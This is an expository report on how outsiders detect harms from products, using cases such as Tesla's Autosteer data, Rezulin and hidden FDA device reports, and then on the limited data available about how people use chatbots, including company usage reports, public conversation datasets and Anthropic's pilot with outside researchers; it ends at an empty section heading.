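
After a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in Florida in May 2016, NHTSA examined the system. In January 2017, it reported that among Teslas with Autopilot hardware, the rate of crashes in which an air bag deployed had fallen by almost 40% after the cars received Autosteer, the software that keeps a car in its lane. The rate fell from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, according to Electrek. NHTSA did not publish the number of crashes or miles used to calculate these rates.

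In February 2017, Quality Control Systems, a small statistics company in Maryland, requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency, though the agency may withhold confidential business information. The law doesn't cover companies' own files, so it is useful only once a government has collected something. The company's *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) describes what followed. NHTSA missed its own deadline, and the company sued in June. The agency then refused the request because it thought disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court ruled against the agency, the government released the spreadsheet in November 2018, 641 days after the request.

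The problem was the denominator. To calculate a rate before and after Autosteer, NHTSA needed each car's mileage when the software arrived. Tesla had instead supplied the last reading before installation and the first reading after it. For many cars these were far apart, and for others one or both were missing. NHTSA counted the unknown miles as zero but kept the crashes:

| What the data showed about mileage at installation | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
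|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only a reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| No readings around installation | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

The bottom row reproduces NHTSA's result, a drop from 1.3 crashes per million miles (86 in 64.8 million) to 0.8 (192 in 235.9 million). But 18 of the 86 earlier crashes involved cars for which NHTSA had counted no earlier miles.

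The second row is just as bad, because NHTSA left out the roughly 58 million miles those cars drove between their two readings. If most of that driving came after installation, Autosteer looks very effective. If it all came before, the crash rate rose from about 0.44 to 0.71 per million miles. The data can't show which is right. However, the missing miles were concentrated in cars with the fewest recorded miles before Autosteer, which suggests that NHTSA undercounted the earlier driving in particular.

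Only the 5,714 cars in the top row had complete data, and their crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This does not show that Autosteer causes crashes, because these cars were 13% of the total and may have been unusual. In the company's own statistical model, cars that were driven further were less likely to crash, an implausible result that may mean even these figures were unreliable. Quality Control Systems said it could not judge how trustworthy the data were.

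It also doubted that Tesla knew of every crash, because a severe crash might stop the car from transmitting data. Senator Markey's office has since raised the same objection to Tesla's own published safety statistics. The lawsuit let outsiders check NHTSA's arithmetic, but the records still came from Tesla.

NHTSA had begun to describe its comparison as "cursory" in May 2018, before it released the data. By then Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had publicized the 40% figure and newspapers had repeated it. NHTSA opened another investigation of Autopilot in 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. It found "a trend of avoidable crashes" involving hazards that an attentive driver would have seen, and Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023. The reanalysis removed the best official evidence that Autosteer made the cars safer, but there is no sign that it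 prompted the 2021 investigation.

### David Willman and Rezulin

Reporters sometimes obtain records that they could not get by request. David Willman of the *Los Angeles Times* spent about two years investigating Rezulin (troglitazone), a diabetes drug that Warner-Lambert began selling in the United States in 1997 after an accelerated FDA review. Its British seller withdrew it that December because of liver damage, but it was still available in the United States more than two years later.

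In December 1998, Willman reported that Rezulin was a suspect in 33 deaths. He used internal documents and interviews with people inside the FDA as well as reports to the agency. He revealed that an FDA medical officer, John Gueriguian, had raised concerns about the drug's effects on the liver before it was approved, and that the agency had taken him off the review. In early 2000 another FDA doctor, Robert Misbin, gave internal correspondence to members of Congress because he wanted the drug withdrawn. Willman reported that the agency was threatening to dismiss Misbin. Warner-Lambert withdrew Rezulin on March 21, 2000, at the FDA's request.

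The company blamed sensational media coverage for making it impossible for patients and doctors to weigh the drug's risks fairly. The FDA's reason for the withdrawal was that doctors could now prescribe rosiglitazone, a similar drug that did not seem to harm the liver in the same way. QuarterWatch pointed out that rosiglitazone's heart risks led the agency to restrict it ten years later. The articles probably hastened the withdrawal, but the doctors who objected from inside the FDA deserve much of the credit.

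Willman later counted 1,002 deaths reported for seven drugs that had left the market, including Rezulin and dexfenfluramine. Rezulin accounted for 391 of them. His article acknowledged that a report does not prove that a drug caused a death. The FDA had linked Rezulin to 63 deaths from liver failure, but many of the other people whose deaths were reported had had diabetes for years and may have died of its complications.

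The liver cases, like the birth defects Lenz reported, were convincing because the condition was otherwise so rare. Sudden liver failure without an obvious cause affects about one person in a million each year, so only a handful of cases should have occurred by chance among the roughly 2 million Americans who took Rezulin.

### The Implant Files

In November 2018 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the Implant Files, an investigation of medical devices by more than 250 journalists in 36 countries. Most governments publish nothing like MAUDE, so the reporters used public-records requests to collect recalls and safety warnings from around the world, and put them in a searchable public database. Patients could then check whether another country had recalled a device still on sale in their own.

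For the United States, the journalists analyzed MAUDE and found more than 1.7 million injuries and nearly 83,000 deaths from 2008 to 2017 with a suspected link to a device (Kenner, 2026, *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*). The day after the first articles appeared, the FDA announced plans to modernize its main route for clearing new devices, under which a company shows that its product resembles one already on sale. The agency must have been working on the plan for some time, though the reporters' questions may have affected the date of the announcement.

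The 83,000 deaths were only suspected of being linked to devices. People with heart implants have heart disease, and many of them would have died anyway. The FDA cautions against treating MAUDE reports as evidence of cause, and the total doesn't establish how many deaths were due to a faulty device or whether devices were becoming more dangerous. The reports are better evidence of how many serious events the FDA had been told about, although the injury count was incomplete because manufacturers had been sending many reports elsewhere.

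### A million missing device reports

Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the surgical stapler locked. These staplers cut and seal tissue in one movement, and a failure on a major blood vessel can kill the patient. He searched MAUDE for similar cases and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

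In March 2019, Christina Jewett's *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, published by KFF Health News, revealed that the FDA had allowed makers of about 100 kinds of device to report malfunctions and injuries in spreadsheets the public could not see. Makers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents through this "alternative summary reporting" program since 2016. They still had to report deaths to MAUDE, the FDA's public database. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions.

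Jewett found the program by searching public records for passing references to "exemptions". One of the few was in a 2004 article by Lori Brown, an FDA official who had used the hidden reports in her own research. After months of questions, the FDA confirmed that the program existed and supplied some totals. Freedom-of-information requests helped little before publication. Officials saw no "compelling need" to hurry, and estimated that one set of records would take 22 months.

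The FDA started the program in 2000 because about 15 people were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical, and a spreadsheet made it easier to notice a sudden increase. The agency at first published the list of exempt devices but later stopped, and by 2019 even Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said he had never heard of the program. An FDA official maintained that it covered only well-known problems, but Kwazneski had not known about them. A former manager at a device company told Jewett that sales representatives could print out the public reports and use them to give doctors an overly favorable impression of a device.

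Other exemptions distorted the public counts in different ways. Makers of pelvic mesh could file a single "injury" report with a spreadsheet of up to 1,175 injuries from lawsuits attached, which would have counted as one report. Ending an exemption could also mislead. Medtronic reported about 1,000 malfunctions and injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption ended. An analyst who didn't know about the change might have concluded that the staples had become much worse.

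The article had quick results. The FDA began a safety review of staplers, ended the program in 2019, and released 5.7 million of the hidden reports that June. In 2021 it moved staplers into a category with stricter oversight.

None of this established how often staplers fail, because there was no count of operations by which to divide the 10,000 malfunctions. In individual lawsuits, the manufacturer Covidien argued either that patients could not prove a defect or that the surgeon had misused the stapler, and a malfunction report can't settle such disputes. Jewett could still show from the FDA's own totals that the public database was missing nearly all of the reports, which did not require proving that staplers were dangerous.

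The FDA kept some summary reporting through a replacement program, introduced in 2018, in which companies publicly file summaries of malfunctions for more than 5,600 types of device. In November 2026, Kenner described a BMJ study that found the agency had also continued to grant exemptions without announcing them. In 57% of the summary reports, the company had selected a category that means no device problem or user error had been identified. In 11%, the company wrongly stated that the report covered only one event, so anyone counting events would miss about 12,000 of them.

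## How each source knew who had used the product

People who file a complaint name the product because they already blame it. Most other outsiders started with an injury or a crash and had to find out separately what product the person had been using. The table compares where they got that information and what other information they had.

| Source and product | Record of use | Version | Outcome | Comparison group | Result |
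|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm: Firestone tires | Claims handlers' phone calls | Tire model | Tread separations | None | Found the pattern |
| HLDI: antilock brakes | Vehicle identification number | Model year | Insurance claims | Same models a year earlier | Overturned carmakers' safety claims |
| HLDI: partial automation | Carmakers' lists of equipped cars | Optional features | Insurance claims | Similar cars without the system | Overturned its own early finding of a benefit |
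| Swiss Re: Waymo taxis | Waymo's mileage | Driverless operation | Liability claims | Human drivers | Confirmed a low claim rate |
| Lenz: thalidomide | Mothers' memories | Brand | Limb defects | Earlier births in Hamburg | Found the cause |
| Herbst: DES | Mothers' histories | Drug | Vaginal cancer | Four women per patient | Found the cause |
| Mayo Clinic and Fargo: fen-phen | Patients' histories and records | Drug combination | Valve disease | None | Found the pattern |
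| Health plans: Vioxx | Prescriptions filled | Drug and dose | Heart attacks | Users of other painkillers, past users | Confirmed the risk, overturned Merck's explanation |
| Australian registry: ASR hip | Hospitals' reports of operations | Model | Repeat operations | Other hips | Found the problem, overturned DePuy's explanation |
| Finnish registers: Pandemrix | Vaccination records | Vaccine and date | Narcolepsy | Unvaccinated children | Confirmed the risk |
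| French insurance fund: Mediator | Payments for prescriptions | Drug | Valve replacements | Other people with diabetes | Confirmed the risk |
| Sentinel: modafinil in pregnancy | Insurance claims | Drug | Malformations | Other pregnancies | Did not confirm the suspicion |
| QuarterWatch: varenicline | Reports to the FDA | Drug | Psychiatric harm | Reports about nicotine products | Found a signal that a trial did not support |
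| Quality Control Systems: Tesla's Autosteer | Tesla's mileage readings | Before or after the update | Air-bag deployments | Same cars before the update | Overturned NHTSA's figure |
| KFF Health News: surgical staplers | Manufacturers' reports | Type of device | Malfunctions | None | Found that most reports were hidden |

Most discoveries depended on someone asking a patient, a mother or a policyholder about the product, while most confirmations used records that a pharmacy, clinic or insurer had made before the injury. The Australian registry could both discover and confirm a harm because hospitals report the model of every artificial hip at the time of the operation.

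Records of who had used a product were usually harder to get than records of the outcome. For partial automation, Waymo's taxis and Autosteer, the records of use came from the company. Pharmacies record prescriptions in order to be paid, but a software update goes straight from the manufacturer to the car, so nobody else has a reason to record it.

### Codes on drugs, cars and tires

Manufacturers put identifying codes on many products, but a code helps outsiders only if someone else records it. An American pharmacy puts a National Drug Code on each claim it sends to an insurer. The code identifies the company, the drug, its strength and the size of the package. Researchers can estimate the daily dose from the code, the number of tablets and how many days they should last. The claims don't show whether the patient took the tablets, and they leave out drugs that weren't billed to the insurer,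 such as free samples.

A vehicle identification number is more specific because it belongs to a single car. Insurers record it to know which car they are covering.

Tires also carry a code that identifies the plant and week of manufacture, but the people who fit and insure tires seldom have a reason to copy it. When NHTSA timed its testers on 33 vehicles, they took nearly three to nearly six minutes to write down the codes on four tires, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *NHTSA Says Electronic Tire Registration Feasible*. They took longest when the full codes faced inward. A scanner could read an electronic tag from two feet away whichever way the tire faced, but the tags then in use had too little memory to hold the code.

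Poor records also make recalls less effective. For decades, tire dealers only had to hand customers a registration card to fill in and mail. Tire recalls reached about 30% of the affected tires on average, compared with at least 72% for vehicles and child seats. State Farm's claims handlers recorded the make of tire, which was enough to reveal a problem with Firestone. Investigators also needed to know where and when each tire was made to trace the worst ones to the Decatur plant.

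### The implant label and the insurance claim

Medical implants have had a good identification code for years, but American insurance claims still don't include it. The FDA requires manufacturers to label devices with this code, called a *unique device identifier* (UDI). FDAnews' *Lawmakers Say Insurance Claims Should Include High Risk Device Identifiers* explains that the first part, the device identifier, gives the company and the version or model. The second part can give the batch or serial number.

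A hospital that claims payment from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, states which operation it performed. But the claim form had no field for the device, according to HHS OIG's *Shortcomings of Device Claims Data Complicate and Potentially Increase Medicare Costs*, a 2017 audit by the health department's inspector general. To find out what Medicare was spending to replace failed implants, the auditors had to subpoena the manufacturers for lists of patients, as HealthExec's *OIG recommends adding medical device info to CMS claims forms* reported. For seven devices, the cost to Medicare from 2005 to 2014 was $1.5 billion, and patients paid an estimated $140 million more (Becker's Hospital Review's *OIG*).

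The effort to fix this began in 2013, according to FDA (2023). The Pew Charitable Trusts, with support from two health systems and the insurer Aetna, asked for a device field in the standard electronic claim. X12, the organization that writes the standard, formed a special committee to consider it. Citeline's *Pressure On CMS To Add UDI To Claims Forms Continues* describes how hospital and physician groups objected to the extra work. The health department announced its support for the field in July 2016, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2017).

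Under the committee's compromise, a claim would carry only the first part of the code, the device identifier, and only for high-risk implants when both the hospital and the insurer agreed to exchange it. Without the second part, researchers could have spotted a bad model such as the ASR, but not a bad batch from one factory.

The new format, though a compromise, has a place for devices that surgeons remove as well as those they implant, as Sheppard explains in *New X12 Publications Support Inclusion of Device Identifiers*. Claims could therefore show which artificial hip a patient received and that a surgeon later removed it. X12 has published formats with these fields since the autumn of 2020, but federal rules still required hospitals and insurers to use an older version without them.

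In June 2023, a committee that advises the health department recommended against adopting a newer version. The FDA was disappointed and argued that hospital records could not replace claims, because patients often get later treatment somewhere other than the hospital that implanted their device.

X12 tried again in December 2025 with another version (X12, 2026), which presumably keeps the device field. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, asked the industry group WEDI to collect opinions. WEDI's *Federal Policy Consultation Report* (2026) describes responses ranging from strong support to worries about cost and disruption. Some respondents wanted to update only the messages that hospitals use to check a patient's coverage or a claim's progress, which would leave the claim itself without the device field.

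CMS has tentatively scheduled a proposed rule on the new claim format for December 2026. WEDI's *2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) summarizes the rule without mentioning device identifiers. In late October, the proposal was not yet on the government's list of rules awaiting White House review (*Executive Order Review Search Results*), so it may well be late. Many in the industry want about 24 months to prepare after a final rule. If they got that time, and the proposal appeared on schedule and became final a year later, hospitals would not have to use the new format until the end of 2029. Years ago, RAPS reported, Josh Rising of Pew warned that missing an earlier revision could mean waiting until about 2030, which he called "simply unacceptable".

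Hospital records are improving sooner. From 2027, hospitals in a Medicare reporting program must attest that they store each implant's complete UDI in their electronic records, according to WEDI (2026). The complete UDI includes the second part of the code, so researchers will be able to study individual batches. But they will have to link the hospital's records to an insurer's to find out what happened to patients who went elsewhere.

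### The arithmetic of missed exposure

Missing records do limited damage if researchers can see that they are missing. Researchers comparing two hip implant models can leave out patients whose model is unknown, although this makes the study smaller and may bias it if those patients are unusual. The damage is worse when a patient with a missing record looks like someone who never used the product. Patients can appear to be non-users because they have no prescription on file or because their doctor never asked about use.

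Suppose a study covers 100,000 people. In a year, 2 in 1,000 non-users and 6 in 1,000 users fall ill, so the true relative risk is 3. The records identify only 30% of users, and the researchers count everyone else as a non-user.

If 10% of people use the product, there are 10,000 users, of whom 60 fall ill. The records identify 3,000 of these users, including 18 who are ill. The other 7,000, including 42 who are ill, are counted as non-users, which raises the illness rate in that group from 2 to about 2.3 per 1,000. The relative risk appears to be 6 divided by 2.3, or about 2.6. The table gives the same calculation for more popular products.

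| Share of people who use the product | Recorded users | Cases among them | Supposed non-users | Cases among them | Rate per 1,000 supposed non-users | Apparent relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 | 18 | 97,000 | 222 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 15,000 | 90 | 85,000 | 310 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 27,000 | 162 | 73,000 | 398 | 5.5 | 1.1 |

The records are equally incomplete in all three rows, but the share of supposed non-users who really use the product rises from 7% to 41% and then to 86%. If *R* is the true relative risk and *q* is this share, the apparent relative risk is *R* / (1 + *q*(*R* − 1)). Under-recording therefore hides a harm most when use is common.

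Missing some of a product's users lowers the measured relative risk more when the product is widely used. About 4% of the people in the French fund's study of diabetes had taken Mediator. If the fund had failed to identify a random 70% of them, its relative risk would have fallen only from about 4 to about 3.7. Pandemrix was far more widely used, and the same error in Finland would have cut the relative risk from 12.7 to about 3. Chatbots are also popular, and doctors often don't record chatbot use in patients' notes.

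An estimate of the total harm is too low even when use is rare. In the first row of the table, the product causes 40 extra cases of illness, but a researcher who trusted the records would attribute only about 11 to it.

The opposite mistake, recording people as users when they are not, matters most when few people use the product. Suppose 1% of people use it and the records identify all of them, but also wrongly include 1% of non-users. Almost half of the recorded users would then be non-users, and a true relative risk of 3 would appear as 2. If half of all people used the product, the same error would barely change the result.

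### Misremembered use

These calculations assume that the records miss the same share of sick and healthy users. Interviews can easily miss a larger share of the healthy users, because people who are ill try harder to remember what they used. This can make a safe product look dangerous.

Suppose that 10% of 100,000 people use the product, and that it is harmless, so users and non-users both have a 2 in 1,000 risk of illness. If interviewers identify 30% of the healthy users but 60% of the sick ones, they will record 3,006 users, 12 of them ill, a rate of 4 per 1,000. The rate among everyone else will be about 1.9 per 1,000, so the product will seem to double the risk.

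When researchers must rely on interviews because they have no prescription records, they can reduce this problem by choosing controls who have a similar reason to remember. Frachon did this by choosing other patients with leaking heart valves. People may still forget a drug they took 20 years earlier, but the two groups are more likely to forget it at the same rate.

### Changing versions

Researchers can identify every user correctly and still miss a harm if they don't know which version of the product each person used. Suppose a product has four equally popular versions, and one triples the risk of an illness while the others are safe. The relative risk for all users together would be 1.5, which researchers might dismiss as confounding. For users of the harmful version alone it would be 3, which is harder to dismiss.

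Outsiders usually depend on the manufacturer to mark a change to a product. Antilock brakes were easy to study because GM introduced them with a new model year. But when a GM engineer approved a stronger ignition switch in 2006, the company kept the old part number, so anyone who sorted the switches by number would have mixed the defective ones with the stronger ones.

It is harder to know who has used a software product because the product can change after someone buys it. Even Tesla's own data lacked the exact mileage at which most of its cars received Autosteer. A public release date helps only if most users receive the update at about the same time. If a company gives the update to a few users first, or runs several versions at once, outsiders need to know which users had which version.

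### Products that nearly everyone uses

As a product becomes more popular, researchers have fewer non-users to compare with its users, and those who remain may be unusual. For example, parents who refuse a routine vaccine may take their children to the doctor less often, so their children may be less likely to be diagnosed with any condition.

One solution is to compare people before and after they start using the product, as the Finnish study of Pandemrix partly did. This works only if researchers have good records from before people started and nothing else changed at the same time. The comparison is impossible for people who have used the product for as long as the records go back.

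Researchers can also compare one product with another, as they did with Vioxx and celecoxib. But if both products triple the risk of an illness, the relative risk between them is 1, and both will look harmless.

Researchers can also compare heavy users with light users, since a harmful product often causes more harm at higher doses. The Vioxx studies could do this because pharmacies had recorded the strength and number of tablets dispensed, not just who received them.

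## What outsiders know about how people use chatbots

When someone types a question into ChatGPT or Claude, it goes straight to the developer, with no intermediary to record it as a pharmacist records the drugs they dispense. The developer can store the text along with the time, the account and the version of the model that answered. These *usage data* are by far the best record of who used a chatbot and how. Outsiders have only the summaries that developers publish and the relatively few conversations that users have handed over or made public.

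### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Both companies publish reports on how people use their chatbots. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how language models treat different kinds of people, uses eight of these reports, published between September 2025 and June 2026.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* (2025) announced the largest study of consumer ChatGPT use up to then. By July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week, according to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The study used a random sample of about a million messages from logged-in adults who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, Sherwood News reported. Because the sample left out children, the study could not have shown whether ChatGPT harmed teenagers in particular.

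The sample also contained few messages about rare subjects. A topic that came up in one message in 10,000 would appear about 100 times in the sample, but 1.8 million times a week on ChatGPT.

OpenAI now publishes newer figures through a project called Signals, which it promises to update quarterly and which includes only aggregated data. In the October 2026 figures, writing made up 21% of ChatGPT requests, down from 34% in July 2024 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). OpenAI acknowledges that its ChatGPT data leave out enterprise accounts and Codex, its coding tool, and so probably underrepresent business and technical use. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, noted that requests for information grew less than in OpenAI's earlier data. Improved methods may explain the difference, but outsiders cannot check this because the messages are not public.

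Anthropic's main series of usage reports is the Economic Index. For the first edition, Claude sorted about a million conversations by matching them to tasks in O\*NET, a US government catalogue of occupations. O\*NET suits conversations about work better than personal ones, but later editions also cover personal use and coursework. In February 2026, computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, while coding help made up 4.6% of ChatGPT requests in OpenAI's October figures. The two companies define their categories differently, but the gap is large enough to show that one chatbot's users are a poor guide to another's.

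Surveys don't depend on developers. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) cites a survey of American workers in which the most common 5% of tasks accounted for 19% of AI use, compared with 57% in chat data. One likely reason is that chat data count conversations, so a programmer who opens 50 a day has as much weight as 50 people who open one each. Polls can also supply a denominator by estimating how many people use AI. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. But polls rely on people's memories, and few people could say which version of a model they had used.

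Developers could publish much more. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) combined records of ChatGPT use at listed companies with those companies' revenue and staff numbers, and grouped users' job titles. It measured productivity rather than harm, but it shows that someone with access to usage data can link it to other records.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI developers on how much they disclose. How people use the models, and with what effects, was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that fall may be artificial, because the 2025 index rewrote many of the questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14.

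### WildChat and ShareChat

WildChat is the most independent of the large collections of chatbot conversations. Researchers created it by offering free access to ChatGPT models on a public website. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) explains that users had to consent twice, in exchange, to the collection and publication of their conversations. The researchers collected the conversations themselves, so OpenAI could not select or withhold any of them.

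WildChat's users are unusual, though. Its website is on Hugging Face, a platform for AI programmers, and *Consent in Crisis* (2024) suggests this may attract technical people or those who want to test ChatGPT's limits. Heavy users also account for a larger share of WildChat than of a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot conversations. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) found that a large percentage of WildChat conversations were requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

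WildChat's users also reached the model through a plain web page instead of the OpenAI app that most people used. *ShareChat* (2025) criticizes datasets of this kind because a generic interface removes the tools that affect how people behave. WildChat would miss any harm that depended on a feature of the app, such as its memory of earlier conversations. People who know that strangers will read their messages are presumably also less likely to confide in the chatbot.

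ShareChat avoids the first of these problems. It consists of conversations that users of five commercial chatbots chose to share publicly, so the exchanges took place in the real products. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes a version with 129,584 conversations, 73% of them from ChatGPT and only 911 from Claude. But people share conversations that are funny, useful or impressive, and someone in the middle of a breakdown may not share anything. The chatbots' developers also run the sharing features, so they could probably cut off the supply of conversations by changing them.

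Each dataset of chatbot conversations seems to have its own peculiarities. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a program to identify which of seven datasets a conversation came from. Using only the user's words, with obvious markers removed, the program was right 53% of the time, against 14% for random guessing. When they compared three pairs of datasets using conversations matched for their mix of topics, purposes and lengths, accuracy fell by only three to six percentage points. Adjusting a dataset to match the general population's topics would therefore probably leave many of its peculiarities in place. The study covered only English conversations and can't show which dataset is closest to ordinary use.

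### People who donate their histories

In *data donation*, users give researchers a copy of their own conversation history. The chatbot's developer made the records but doesn't choose who takes part. Researchers can also follow one person over months, which they can't do with published averages. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) compares the companies' population-level studies to satellite images of a continent, which show forests and cities but not life on the streets.

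The largest of these projects is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*. An opt-in panel of 73,852 Americans shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, and the published figures cover 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults, or about one per person per week. The researchers also have some information about the panelists, so they could find, for example, that mothers ask about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers.

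Its results also depend heavily on definitions. Health was the main subject of 10% of conversations, but the figure was 22% when a classifier was applied to every conversation and emotional support counted as health. Politics, government or law came up in 7.8% of conversations, about twice the 3.3% to 3.9% that *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* found in WildChat and a similar dataset. But more than half of the Rutgers conversations in this category were about the user's own taxes, benefits or legal affairs. Those about society at large made up roughly 3.4% of all conversations, so the two sources may agree.

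Other panels are smaller. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used the chat histories of 2,626 Americans whom the company Measure Protocol had recruited and paid. These participants sent ChatGPT and Gemini more than 1.1 million prompts in four months, an average of over 100 per person each month. *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) collected 48,495 conversations from 82 adults, who received a report on their own habits.

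Many people decline to donate their chat histories, even when they already take part in research for money. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that only 767 of 2,884 participants completed the study and donated their ChatGPT history. If the other three quarters had more to hide, the study would underestimate it. Someone who has been hospitalized, or who believes the chatbot is a god, seems especially unlikely to give a survey company their chat history.

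Researchers can sometimes study a product only if its users donate their data. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined donated transcripts of conversations with Replika and Character.AI, two companion apps whose data researchers can't otherwise get. Of the 553 transcripts, only 145 remained after the researchers removed very short ones and role-play unconnected with the user's real life. The transcripts didn't record how users had configured their companions, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the companions' behavior came from those settings.

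One commercial panel comes closer to showing what people do after a conversation. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) linked panelists' chats to their later searches and web browsing, and found that a chatbot's recommendations could move people toward brands they had shown no interest in. The same method might show whether people who discuss suicide with a chatbot later search for a helpline or for suicide methods. Such a finding would be hard to check, though, because the study did not disclose the panel's size.

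### The AI Observatory

In 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions combined seven existing datasets into a public resource called the AI Observatory. According to Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, it contains 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 between about 5,000 consenting users and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Anka Reuel, who co-led the project, said of the AI companies' own reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

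The Observatory's advantage is that it can apply one set of categories to several companies' products, whereas each company devises its own. Its researchers found differences between models, and between uses of the same model, that the company reports tended to miss.

The Observatory is better suited to corroborating broad patterns than to finding harms. It has about five conversations per user, too few to show someone deteriorating, and an average of about 470 per model. It meets the definition of an independent source, since no single developer selected its conversations or can withhold them. But its users are volunteers, and combining seven datasets doesn't cancel out the resulting bias if all seven rely on people who agreed to take part.

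### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

Anthropic took a different approach in 2026 by letting outsiders query its own records. It believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains the procedure.

Anthropic began in February by choosing three groups it already knew: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group decided what to study and wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation in a sample, such as whether the assistant disagreed with the user. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the Stanford group's paper, used 17 such questions. Anthropic's staff helped with the wording.

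The groups next tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check whether Claude's answers made sense. WildChat's users are more casual than Claude's, so some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on the real data.

After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran each analysis on its own computers, using about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The samples came from individual users on free and paid plans, and excluded business accounts and companies that build products on Claude. The software, Anthropic Insights, grouped similar answers into categories, discarded those with too few users, and produced descriptions and totals. The researchers never saw a conversation. Anthropic's staff read every category first and altered or removed some of those that revealed how people had got around Claude's safeguards:

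| Group | Conversations | Categories altered or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 3.0% |

The Oxford figures exclude one question whose results Anthropic withheld entirely, because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had made them misleading.

Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the results. In two weeks, the team identified no users but linked one category to a popular open-source project.

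The groups then had about 60 days to write up their findings. Their contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. A company that disliked a result could interpret the last two broadly. Anthropic says it asked only for corrections to how the researchers described its methods, and that they were free to publish inconvenient findings.

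The arrangement resembles the FDA's Sentinel system, but Sentinel's data partners are insurers, which have no stake in defending a drug. Here the researchers' questions were independent, but the records came from Anthropic, which made the product, drew the sample, ran the analysis and could withhold the results.

None of the three groups set out to find injuries. The Stanford group, for instance, found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. The Oxford group is studying how users feel, but it must rely on Claude's reading of their messages. When Anthropic first tested the software, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their category, but that test covered only topics, not judgments about users' emotions or Claude's behavior.

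Anthropic strongly advises against using the categories to estimate how common a harm is, because its instructions to Claude favor descriptions of harmful behavior. When asked what went wrong in a conversation, Claude will find something even when nothing did, so a correct answer may end up under "overconfidence". The company has an interest in discouraging alarming statistics about its product, but its explanation is specific, and outside researchers could test it on WildChat. They could also reduce the problem by letting Claude answer that nothing was wrong.

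Even with better questions, the pilot's design would miss harms that develop slowly. Each study drew a separate random sample of conversations, and so far Anthropic has not supported research that follows the same users over time. If a person became delusional over 200 conversations, the sample might include only one of them.

### How many people a rare harm requires

The size of a collection of conversations can be misleading, because harms happen to people. Suppose that a chatbot seriously harmed one in 10,000 of its users. This is how many affected people each source would contain if its users were typical:

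| Source | Users | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 82 | 0.01 |
| Measure Protocol panel | 2,626 | 0.3 |
| AI Observatory | about 5,000 | 0.5 |
| Rutgers University panel | 73,852 | 7 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 210,000 | 21 |
| ChatGPT's weekly users, July 2025 | 700 million | 70,000 |

LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from a website where people tried out and compared chatbots in 2023. Anthropic analyzed them and found a large group of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. Many of the site's users were therefore probably testing the models.

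The Rutgers panel is large enough to contain a few cases, and a researcher who read those people's chat histories might notice a pattern, as the Mayo Clinic's doctors did with fen-phen. The doctors, however, could examine their patients' heart valves. A chat history may show that someone was in distress, but it seldom shows what happened afterward.

### Unannounced changes to the model

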